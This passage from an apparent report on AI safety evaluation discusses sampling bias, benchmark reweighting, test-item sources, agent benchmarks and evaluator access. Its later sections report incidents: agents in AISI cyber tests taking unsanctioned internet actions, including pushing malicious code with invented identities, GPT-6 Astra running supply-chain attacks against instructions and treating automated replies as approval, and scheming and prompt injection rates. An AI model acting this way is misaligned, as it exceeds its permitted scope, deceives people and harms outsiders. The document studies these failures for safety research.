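A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. The Axios-Ipsos poll did well because of how it recruited people, which included supplying tablets and internet access to those who had none at home. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India and found an average error of 37% in one with a typical sample of 25,000 and 14% in one with a typical sample of 2,700. Both surveys' estimates were too high.

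*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Delphi-Facebook survey's researchers, argues that Meng's framework leaves out sources of survey error other than biased sampling, and that it cannot show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends, one of their survey's main purposes. The first point is fair. Bradley and colleagues say that their estimate of ρ absorbs errors from causes such as question wording, and is therefore not strictly a correlation. The second point is right in principle, because a constant error cancels out of a trend, but this error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March, the two large surveys' rankings of the states also barely matched the CDC's, although the match was much better by May.

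Meng's identity applies directly to a sample of real conversations, such as those a company reviews from its own logs, but not to a safety suite whose items testers have written. Suppose that users agree to share 1 million conversations out of 100 million, and that conversations in which the chatbot failed are half as likely to be shared as other conversations. If the true failure rate is 1%, the company will measure about 0.5%, with a margin of error of 0.014 points. Here ρ is again about −0.005. For a rare event, even a correlation that small can represent a strong selection effect, so researchers should not apply a value of ρ from elections to chatbot failures.

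The company could not find the error by studying the million conversations more closely. As Meng points out, a sample contains no direct information about ρ, because everyone in it was recorded. Bradley and colleagues could measure the error because someone else had counted the vaccinations. An AI developer has no such count before release and can get one afterwards only by checking its forecasts against real use.

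### Multiplying benchmark failures by real-world prevalence

Few published studies try to reweight a safety benchmark with data from real conversations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) do so as an illustration within a wider review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* For each category of harm, they multiply the share of benchmark requests that a model did not refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat. The result, which they call a calibrated frequency, is meant to estimate how often a message to the model belongs to the category and is not refused.

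The main example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, but the printed table contains a mistake. For violence, it lists a refusal rate of 80.6%, a prevalence of 0.79% and a calibrated frequency of 1.15%. The calibrated frequency cannot be higher than the prevalence, because the model cannot mishandle more violent requests than it receives. The printed inputs give about 0.15% for violence and about 0.90% for sexual content, which the table lists as 0.12%.

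The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and the results for sexual content and violence, as a fuller table in the appendix shows. The appendix gives the refusal rates as 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. The prevalences in the main table are in the correct rows and match WildChat's own figures. The corrected version follows.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Calibrated frequency, per 100,000 messages |
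|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates range only from 81% to 98%, but the last column varies by a factor of about 1,000, mostly because prevalence varies. Yu and colleagues say they aim to show this contrast, not to estimate risk precisely. The contrast remains after the correction, although the main text repeats the misplaced figure for violence.

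The prevalences are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic filters over the WildChat messages. One flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic and the other 8.12%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. Manual checks suggested that most messages flagged by just one filter really were toxic, so each filter misses many toxic messages. The users are also not typical. Zhao and colleagues warn that an anonymous service may attract people who want toxic content, and the filter that flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat flagged only 3.08% in a sample from another large collection of chatbot conversations. Errors of this size could double or halve the figures in the table, but they are too small to account for a thousandfold difference.

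The failure rates are a bigger worry. They come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which gives half a mark to answers that are ambiguous or do not engage with the request, but counts only clear refusals as refusals. One minus the refusal rate is therefore higher than the share of harmful answers.

The method also assumes that the benchmark's requests in each category resemble real ones, and there is good reason to doubt this. Zeng and colleagues had language models draft the prompts and human experts revise them, and they wanted the risky intention to be clear to any reader. The WildChat figures count messages in which a filter detected a certain kind of content. Someone who writes that they have been thinking about suicide may trigger the self-harm filter without asking for anything a chatbot should refuse, and a refusal might be the worst reply. Even within the benchmark,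 models refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders, so the 97.8% depends on how many of each the category contains.

Multiplying by prevalence can also change what a comparison between models measures. In a second illustration, Yu and colleagues tested how current chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assumed that teenagers have about 46,000 such conversations a month with it and about 2,300 with Claude. A public health agency could use that figure to decide where to intervene first, but it doesn't show which model would be safer for a distressed teenager to talk to.

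## Where the test questions come from

A team building a suite can write the questions itself, generate them from templates or with a language model, recruit other people to write them, or take them from older datasets or real conversations. The choice affects which situations the suite samples too heavily and which it leaves out.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) counted how often teams used each method across 144 safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. They started with 44 datasets listed on a public website and added others that readers suggested or that the papers cited. The review covers only text datasets that anyone can download, so it leaves out developers' private tests. Its counts are a baseline for the end of 2024. Of the 144 datasets, 59 came out in that year alone, and Röttger and colleagues expected more in 2025.

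### Researchers' own questions and templates

People wrote the items by hand in 70 of the datasets (48.6%), and most of them also wrote the accompanying papers. Someone writing by hand can include harms that have never occurred, and so appear in no record of past use, and can word each question to test exactly one thing. Small datasets on a single risk are often written this way. The smallest has 40 prompts, all meant to draw out hate speech.

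Test writers can include only what occurs to them, and they tend to write tidy questions. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and in the next message asked for the code of a web page that splits a bill. A researcher writing a mental-health test probably wouldn't think of the second message, but a suite without such changes of subject can't test whether a chatbot loses track of the earlier concern.

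Another 26 datasets (18.1%) consist of templates that a program fills in. HolisticBias combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Templates suit tests of bias because the tester can change one word and see whether the answer changes, and 16 of the 33 bias datasets use them. But the number of cases is a poor measure of coverage. HolisticBias has only 26 sentence patterns, so it would miss a bias that appears only when someone asks for help with a rental contract.

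### Questions that language models generate

Of the 102 datasets that appeared in 2023 and 2024, 21 (20.6%) consist entirely of questions written by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Other teams use a model to expand a short list written by people. One team started with a small set of expert-written cyberattack instructions and expanded it to 1,000 prompts.

Generating test questions with a language model takes little effort, but the questions may not cover new situations. Röttger and colleagues note that a set of 200 harmful questions from GPT-3.5 resembles a set that people wrote by hand. The resemblance is reassuring about quality, but it also means the generated set adds little coverage. A model with safety training may also refuse to write the most harmful requests.

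Automated systems can choose items as well as write them. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, built one for models that read both images and text. They pooled about 300,000 images, of which 134,000 came from existing safety datasets and 106,000 from social media. The system discards prompts of 24 characters or fewer, a rule that would exclude "can I double my dose?" It then writes questions about the images, alters them to make them more harmful and more varied, and scores each candidate item by three criteria. One criterion is separability, meaning how well an item distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. If a share p of the models' answers to an item are harmful, then

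separability = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first criterion is 1 when half the answers are harmful, and 0 when all or none are. The second, harmfulness, is roughly the share of answers that are harmful, and the third rewards variety. If we weight the first two equally and ignore variety, an item that two-thirds of models fail scores highest, at about 1.58. An item that 2% fail scores about 0.16 and has almost no chance of being selected.

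A suite built this way is better suited to ranking models than to estimating how often they fail in use. Zhu and colleagues report a gap of 70 percentage points between the safest and least safe models, wider than the gap on the human-made suites they compared. But questions that reveal a rare failure affecting every model equally would be among the first removed.

### Crowdworkers and competitions

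A much smaller share of the datasets comes from people who interact with a model more freely. Some are crowdworkers paid to do small online tasks. Anthropic, for example, published a large set of crowdworkers' attempts to make a model misbehave. Others are players in public competitions such as Gandalf and HackAPrompt, who try to trick a model into breaking its instructions.

Crowdworkers and competition entrants try things that researchers would not, and they can adapt to the model's replies. But a crowdworker with a quota is more likely to try insults or ask for bomb recipes than to spend a month talking to the model about pills. Competition entrants look for whatever wins, so a competition tends to produce many ways to cause the same failure and no information about failures outside its rules.

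Attack sets, which try to draw unsafe answers from models with safety training, have become more common. Röttger and colleagues found 13 released since August 2023, often using elaborate tricks. They object that such sets may reflect how skilled attackers behave but miss the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm, such as the heart patient.

### Chat logs and the people who share them

Researchers who use real conversations don't have to imagine what users will say, but they need users' consent to share them. To collect WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement about the collection and use of their data, then confirm in a second window that researchers could publish it. The public version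 contains conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024.

It can be hard to predict what people will ask a chatbot from how they found it. Most people don't go to Hugging Face to chat, and Zhao and colleagues think that most of their users probably had links to the IT community, while others came from Reddit forums where someone had posted the address. They warn that this could mean too many coding questions, but in a sample of English conversations, only 6.7% began with coding, while 61.9% began with creative writing or help with writing.

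A rate calculated over all WildChat conversations depends heavily on the habits of a few people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the free chatbots lacked the rate limits of an ordinary account, and cites a comparison in which heavy users accounted for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft Copilot conversations. The "Narotica" jailbreak appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 addresses, an average of about 18 uses each.

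The effect of consent is harder to predict. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that the arrangement may have encouraged people to bring sensitive or forbidden requests to WildChat. In an OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead expected people who agree to publication to hold back sensitive subjects. Both may be right about different subjects. Someone who wants erotic fiction without an account has a reason to use WildChat, while someone worried about a diagnosis may leave after reading that others could see the conversation.

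ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to share after having them, and this selection can have a large effect. The OpenAI filter that flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, a 38-fold difference. People seldom share conversations that embarrass them. A tester who used ShareGPT to estimate how common harmful requests are would conclude that they hardly occur. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, came from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Its users' messages average about 70 tokens, the word fragments that models process, against 296 in WildChat. Visitors who want to see which model answers better may have less reason to paste in a long document.

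WildChat also has few long conversations. Only 3.7% go beyond ten exchanges, and in the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% consisted of a single greeting. It also contains very little of the tool use that current models do. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat could still predict many failure rates in ordinary chat fairly well, but not those tied to tool use.

Collecting data for longer doesn't necessarily help. A later version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period, along with many templated conversations. The study uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

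For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that finds participants for studies, and asked them to request their chat histories under European data protection law and donate them. The resulting 138,000 conversations average about six turns, compared with 2.5 in WildChat, although the two collections may count turns differently. Many of the conversations date from before the study began, when the donors had no reason to expect researchers to read them. The histories also link each person's conversations over months, so a slow change like the heart patient's could show up. But 300 people is a small sample for studying a harm that affects one user in a thousand, and people with the most to hide can decline to take part.

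### The languages of the questions

Of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with other languages. One of those covers 106 languages, but through machine translation from English. Without it, the collection covers 31 languages.

In WildChat, by contrast, only 53% of turns are in English, 13% are in Chinese and 12% are in Russian. If a chatbot's users had that mix of languages, an English-only suite would leave 47% of turns untested. By the formula for untested use in the previous section, the true failure rate could lie anywhere in a range 47 percentage points wide, unless the tester has other evidence about the untested languages.

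Translating English test items helps show whether a model's refusals carry over to another language, but it does not add the insults, laws or political disputes that matter where people speak that language. Röttger and colleagues recommend AyaRedTeaming as an example for future work because local people helped write it for particular languages and cultures. Users also mix languages, which separate single-language tests would miss. One person in WildChat, for example, asked in Chinese for an English dialogue between a student and a psychologist about stress.

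### Why reused questions make suites agree

In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets reused data from older ones. In 2024, 34 of 59 did (57.6%), with 10 drawn entirely from existing data and 24 in part. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare over time. But when a model passes several suites that share questions, the results are not independent evidence that it is safe.

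Suppose two teams each build a suite of 1,000 items, and 600 of the items are the same, so the two suites contain 1,400 different items in total. If a model happens to do well on the shared items, both scores rise. Provided that the items are otherwise independent and vary equally, the chance errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the fraction of each suite that is shared.

The selection effect that suites inherit from a shared source is a bigger problem than that loss of precision. If ten teams each drew a separate sample from one old collection of crowdworkers' attacks, no two suites would share an item, but none would test a topic the crowdworkers never wrote about, such as stopping heart medication. Averaging the ten results would give a very precise estimate of how the model handles that collection, but it would not remove the collection's selection effect. The same can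 happen with chat logs, since several benchmarks already take their items from WildChat.

Training data can also create false agreement between suites. QHarm, a small test set, comes entirely from a dataset that Anthropic published with its work on training a harmless assistant. A model that another developer trained on the same dataset might refuse QHarm's requests because its training data included them or similar ones. It would then do well on every suite that draws on that dataset, without necessarily refusing new requests.

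Suites with no questions in common can also agree because they detect the same general faults, rather than the specific behaviour their users want to measure. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge how 15 models answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One explanation is that how a model behaves in ordinary chats gives some indication of its dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. In that case, the match would confirm which models are better behaved in general but provide little evidence about deception.

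Many teams borrow test items, but they haven't settled on the same datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that 17 of the 26 open safety datasets used across nine popular benchmark collections appeared in only one collection. Reuse of this sort can therefore coexist with the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks with the same label. Disagreement between suites that do share some material deserves more attention, because the overlap should have made their results more similar.

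Developers drew on an even narrower range. Röttger and colleagues read the release documents for 29 leading models as of July 2024 and found quantitative safety results for 16. Across those 16 models, developers used only 14 open datasets in total. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, for eight models and BBQ for six. The five most popular datasets dated from 2020 or 2022, and three of them ask a model to complete a text or respond to old attacks, which differs from how people use current chatbots. For 11 of the 16 models, developers also relied on private data, so outsiders could not check how much those tests overlapped with public ones.

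### A review of 210 benchmarks

SafetyPrompts records how people made the datasets. Yu and colleagues' wider review, whose prevalence figures appear in the previous section, covers the kinds of risk such tests look for. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences, along with a preprint library, for titles and abstracts that contained "benchmark" and a safety-related word. After removing papers that didn't introduce a safety benchmark, they classified the rest in batches until no new patterns appeared, at about 160 papers, and then continued to 210 to make sure.

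A grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, classifies the benchmarks by whether testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it.

| Group | What the benchmarks look for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented harms, using predetermined prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New forms of harms that testers expect but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other research has documented but safety testers overlook | 5 |
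| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Toxicity tests with fixed prompts fall into the first group. GPTFuzz, which automatically varies jailbreaks to find new ones, is in the second. CARNOVEL, in the third, tests how self-driving systems cope with conditions unlike their training data. LLMArena, one of the two in the last group, puts several models together to see how they interact.

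Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out, though many others were marked as doing so in part. 143 (68%) test only exchanges of a single question and answer.

The boundaries between the groups are uncertain. Under the paper's definitions, a fixed list of adversarial prompts is a known known. Yet Yu and colleagues class AdvBench, which they mark as fixed, as a known unknown, and JailbreakBench, which they mark as not fixed, as a known known. One of the five unknown knowns is *Children and the data cycle*, which appears from its title to be an essay on data ethics, not a benchmark.

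The last group is hard to define because testers know about a surprising behaviour once researchers publish a test for it. One of the group's two entries is a set of tests that a language model wrote. It revealed unexpected behaviour when it was new, but anyone who runs it today is checking for behaviour that researchers have already described. Membership of this group seems to depend on how researchers made a benchmark, while membership of the first group depends on what the benchmark contains.

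The paper's description of its coding leaves these doubts open. One passage says that all the authors divided up the benchmarks and checked one another's work, but the caption to the results can be read as saying that one author coded everything and a second reviewed it. Neither passage reports how often the coders disagreed before discussion. Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

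The main finding would hold even if many benchmarks were misclassified. If 30 of the 170 known knowns belonged in other groups, known knowns would still make up two-thirds of the benchmarks. The groups of five and two are too small to support any claim about their exact size. All the shares describe only the published English-language papers that the search found, and each paper counts once, however many developers use it.

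Yu and colleagues propose several ways to widen coverage. One is more open-ended search, using programs that repeatedly rewrite prompts, models that write new tests, and groups of models that interact. Rewriting programs start from existing prompts, so they are good at finding new wordings for known requests. They are less likely to get from a request for a bomb recipe to a very different test, such as a month-long conversation about tablets. Another proposal is to treat familiar machine-learning problems as safety problems, for example by checking whether a model has already seen the test items in training. This would help detect some of the false agreement that reuse produces.

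They also recommend drawing items from real conversations and asking affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they experience. Items drawn from conversations would carry over whatever selection shaped the log. Asking communities would probably do more for the heart patient, because patients and their doctors could describe cases that no log contains, but Yu and colleagues rate it among the proposals that take the most effort.

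The easiest proposal to carry out is for every benchmark to come with a list of what it excludes, such as long conversations, languages other than English or the use of tools. Developers could then see which risks still need a test before release, although the list would not add any test items.

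## What the test environment and the evaluator's access allow to be seen

A suite's test environment can hide a failure even when the questions are well chosen. For example, testers who run an agent without network access will record no network misuse, whatever the agent would do with a connection.

Reweighting does not correct for differences between the test and deployment environments. The formulas for the suite rate and the deployment rate used the same failure probability, f(x), but a different environment can change f(x) itself, so a team could include every kind of request in the right proportion and still measure the wrong rate.

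### Conditions that a failure needs

Suppose testers give an agent that manages office email an imitation mailbox with functions for reading and sending. They can find out whether it forwards a confidential file to the wrong person, but not whether it would delete the mailbox, because they have given it no way to delete anything.

Access to a single tool can greatly affect how often an agent schemes, or covertly works against the people it serves. In their review of agent benchmarks, Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

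Other failures appear only in long tasks. When a task involves more text than a model can process at once, the software around the model replaces older material with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may omit a safety instruction, and cite a user who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox. A ten-step test may end before the software summarises anything.

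Agents that work in teams can fail in ways that a lone agent can't. In AgentLeak, a benchmark of such teams, agents often leaked private data in messages to one another, and auditors who read only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

Simulated services can also create failures that would not occur in use. ToolEmu has GPT-4 imitate the response of every tool, which takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real risks.

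Often a test environment is too easy in some respects and too hard in others. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. The network, as described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), had no human defenders, which made the attack easier, but it also had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit. A mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result shows that the models could break into that network, but nobody can calculate from it how often they would succeed against real companies.

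### What 40 agent benchmarks have in common

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published an analysis of 40 agent-safety benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. They classified each one by how it tests agents and the risk it covers.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Environment | Sandboxed 34, real tools inside containers 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
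| What the agent can use | Fixed set of tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
| Scoring | Rules 28, LLM judge 7, a mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| Source of the pressure to misbehave | Surroundings 13, other agents 9, the task or its incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| Treatment of usefulness | Safety only 24, reported separately 12, combined score 3, needless refusals tested 1 |

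The container tests are isolated too, but they run real software such as web browsers and command lines.

A typical benchmark in this collection gives an agent a short list of tools in an artificial setting and uses rules to check whether the agent did something forbidden. Rules are consistent and inexpensive to run, but a rule that checks for a payment to the attacker's account will not catch an agent that pays the right person twice. If a benchmark measures only safety, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

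Counting benchmarks by risk can make coverage look better than it is. Nine of the 40 focus mainly on groups of agents, but all nine are sandboxed and allow only a fixed set of tools. Seven address memory, and the six devoted to it all test whether an attacker can tamper with what the agent remembers or retrieves. None tests whether a routine summary drops a safety instruction. Seven partly cover robustness, but none has it as its main subject. Robustness here means whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, or whether small errors build up over many steps.

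The first author judged which risks each benchmark covers, and language models then flagged entries to recheck. No second person classified the benchmarks independently. Some entries may be wrong, but it would take many errors to change the finding that most of these tests run in sandboxes.

Li and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that more realistic environments consistently produce higher failure rates. They compare OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers and reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, which reports a 23.9% failure rate for its safest agent. The two benchmarks are about two years apart and use different tasks and models, so realism is only one possible explanation for the difference. The scheming study is better evidence that conditions matter, because its researchers removed one tool and compared the results.

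A reassuring result may also not last as agents become more skilful. In WASP, which tests web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A more skilful agent with the same weakness would do more damage.

### Comparing twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who found so little agreement between rankings, compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench, which members of the same team built, tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

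The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. To calculate it, rank n models from safest to least safe on each of m benchmarks, then add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals will be close together. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Then, if no models tie,

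W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same total. Unrelated rankings from m benchmarks give an average W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, because some models will have low totals by luck.

Li and colleagues' W of 0.10 has a p-value of 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. The calculation uses eleven models because Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm. Recalculating W from the rounded published scores gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, and none of these three values is evidence that the rankings agree.

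They are not strong evidence against it either. With eleven models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. A study this small would usually miss weaker agreement. InjecAgent also contributed very little, because ten of the eleven models scored zero on it.

Benchmarks that measure different risks may rank models differently. If the risks are separate, a low W shows that no single benchmark can represent safety as a whole, and Li and colleagues accept this interpretation.

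It doesn't explain the results on prompt injection, which two of the benchmarks test. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo the attacks succeeded every time, according to rounded scores. Li and colleagues believe the weakness is real, because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They also point out that models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

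The ranking's consistency across workplaces would not reveal a scoring error that affected all of them. Li and colleagues calculate the attack rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If they misread whether a high score means safe or unsafe, the ranking would be reversed in every workplace and still look consistent. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the study's conclusion depends on whether it did. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), which would mean the four benchmarks agree fairly well. Someone should check the original logs before citing the study as proof that agent benchmarks contradict one another.

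The study's proposed reporting standards do not depend on that result. Of the 45 entries in the full comparison, which adds five related datasets and tools to the 40 benchmarks, 26 lack basic details such as the number of tasks or tools. Li and colleagues want each new benchmark to report at least the following:

- the threat it models and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
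- a measure that combines safety with usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- how much results vary between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any LLM judge
- how closely the scores follow the models' general ability

The first two would show readers which failures the environment could have revealed. The list omits whether the developer's safeguards were on, which can matter as much.

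### AISI's tests with internet access

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. It did 122 runs across seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking.

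In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These conditions revealed behaviour that a closed test could not have. Without internet access, an agent might have planned to deceive a stranger but could not have contacted one. Because the agents could also reach the same public websites, later agents found and used messages and accounts that an earlier one had left. If the classifiers had been on, they might have stopped some of this behaviour before anyone saw it. AISI can't tell how much each condition contributed, because it did not repeat the runs with only one of them changed.

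Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave after release, because the public cannot use these models in the configurations AISI tested and few users ask an agent to break into a network. The 8% also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Nine of the 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. The remaining five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

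The runs were not independent either. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted limits. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such actions are elsewhere.

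Anthropic's tests gave a much lower figure. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Those tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and the three incidents occurred because of a faulty configuration. Where the isolation worked, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone outside, so the low figure does not show that Claude behaves thousands of times better in Anthropic's tests.

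AISI then looked for the same behaviour in a safer setting. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate every tool and website, so the agent could not reach anything real. The classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the researchers stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks less often but did not stop. That comparison changes one condition at a time, so it gives better evidence about the cause than the July runs do.

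GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before attacking. The simulation's automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which the model sometimes took as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have said no. The model may also have noticed that its surroundings were artificial. Because the researchers designed the test around a known incident, it is poorly suited to finding failures that nobody has seen before.

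AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and now monitors tests as they run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most of its testing could resume by October. The new controls protect outsiders, but they will also give an agent fewer chances to do what Mythos 5 did in July.

### Testing a model and testing a product

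People use AI models through products that add standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and sometimes human review. Testing the model alone can overstate the product's failure rate, because a filter would have blocked some of the answers, or understate it, because the product lets the model act on things that the test left out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with and without the product's safeguards. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without the outer safeguards, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. Its jailbreak tests also cover only the model, and the company says that classifiers make the released product much harder to misuse. For users under 18, it tested the model with that age group's protections in place.

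Removing the safeguards is a sensible way to find out what would happen once an attacker gets past them. It can also show whether a new model is weaker than the last one, which a strong filter might hide. But it does not show how often a customer will receive a harmful answer.

Finding out how often a product gives harmful answers requires testing its model and filter together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can give the wrong figure. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and a filter stopped 90% of harmful answers in a separate test. If the filter works equally well on the model's own failures, 0.2% of harmful requests will get a harmful answer. But a disguised request that fools the model may also fool the filter. If half of the model's failures are of this kind, and the filter stops only 20% of them but still stops 90% of the rest, the rate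 is 0.9%.

One model can also end up in several products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more time to lose track of an instruction than a chatbot that answers one question.

Government testers in a network of nine countries and the European Union agree that they should evaluate whole systems but have not settled how, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One difficulty is that companies can change a filter or a standing instruction without changing the model, so a test of the whole system can go out of date sooner than a test of the model alone.

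### What outside evaluators usually lack

An academic team usually tests a model through the same interface customers use, so the team sees the requests it sends and the answers it receives. AISI has more access, since developers let it switch off their classifiers, but the developer still holds evidence that outsiders rarely get.

Production logs are the most useful of these records for measuring frequency. Without them, an outsider can't tell how common each kind of request is, or whether a harm has appeared that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. An outside team could not have repeated that comparison. Because the tasks were internal, even this evidence may not represent what customers ask for.

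Reasoning traces, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer, help evaluators understand why a model did something. If an agent fails to carry out a planted instruction, it may have recognised the attack, or it may have tried to obey and made a mistake. Only the first explanation is reassuring, but the outcome is the same in both cases. In the simulated attacks, AISI could read the model's reasoning and found cases where GPT-6 Astra noted that the reply to its request for permission was probably automated, then treated it as approval anyway. Someone who saw only the messages and actions would have thought that the agent had asked for and received consent.

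Traces do not always show what an agent understood about its situation. In its first report on the July incident, AISI said it was still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI published a further inquiry in October, and Anthropic conducted a separate analysis (AISI, 2026). Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

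Outsiders with access only to the final model also cannot compare versions from different stages of training to look for when a behaviour began, as the developer can, or check how a model behaves while the company's own staff use it before release. In Anthropic's three incidents, the two released models carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real. The third model, an unreleased research prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than it should have. Outsiders who tested only the released models could not have made that comparison.

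## How laws, company policies and legal restrictions decide what is tested

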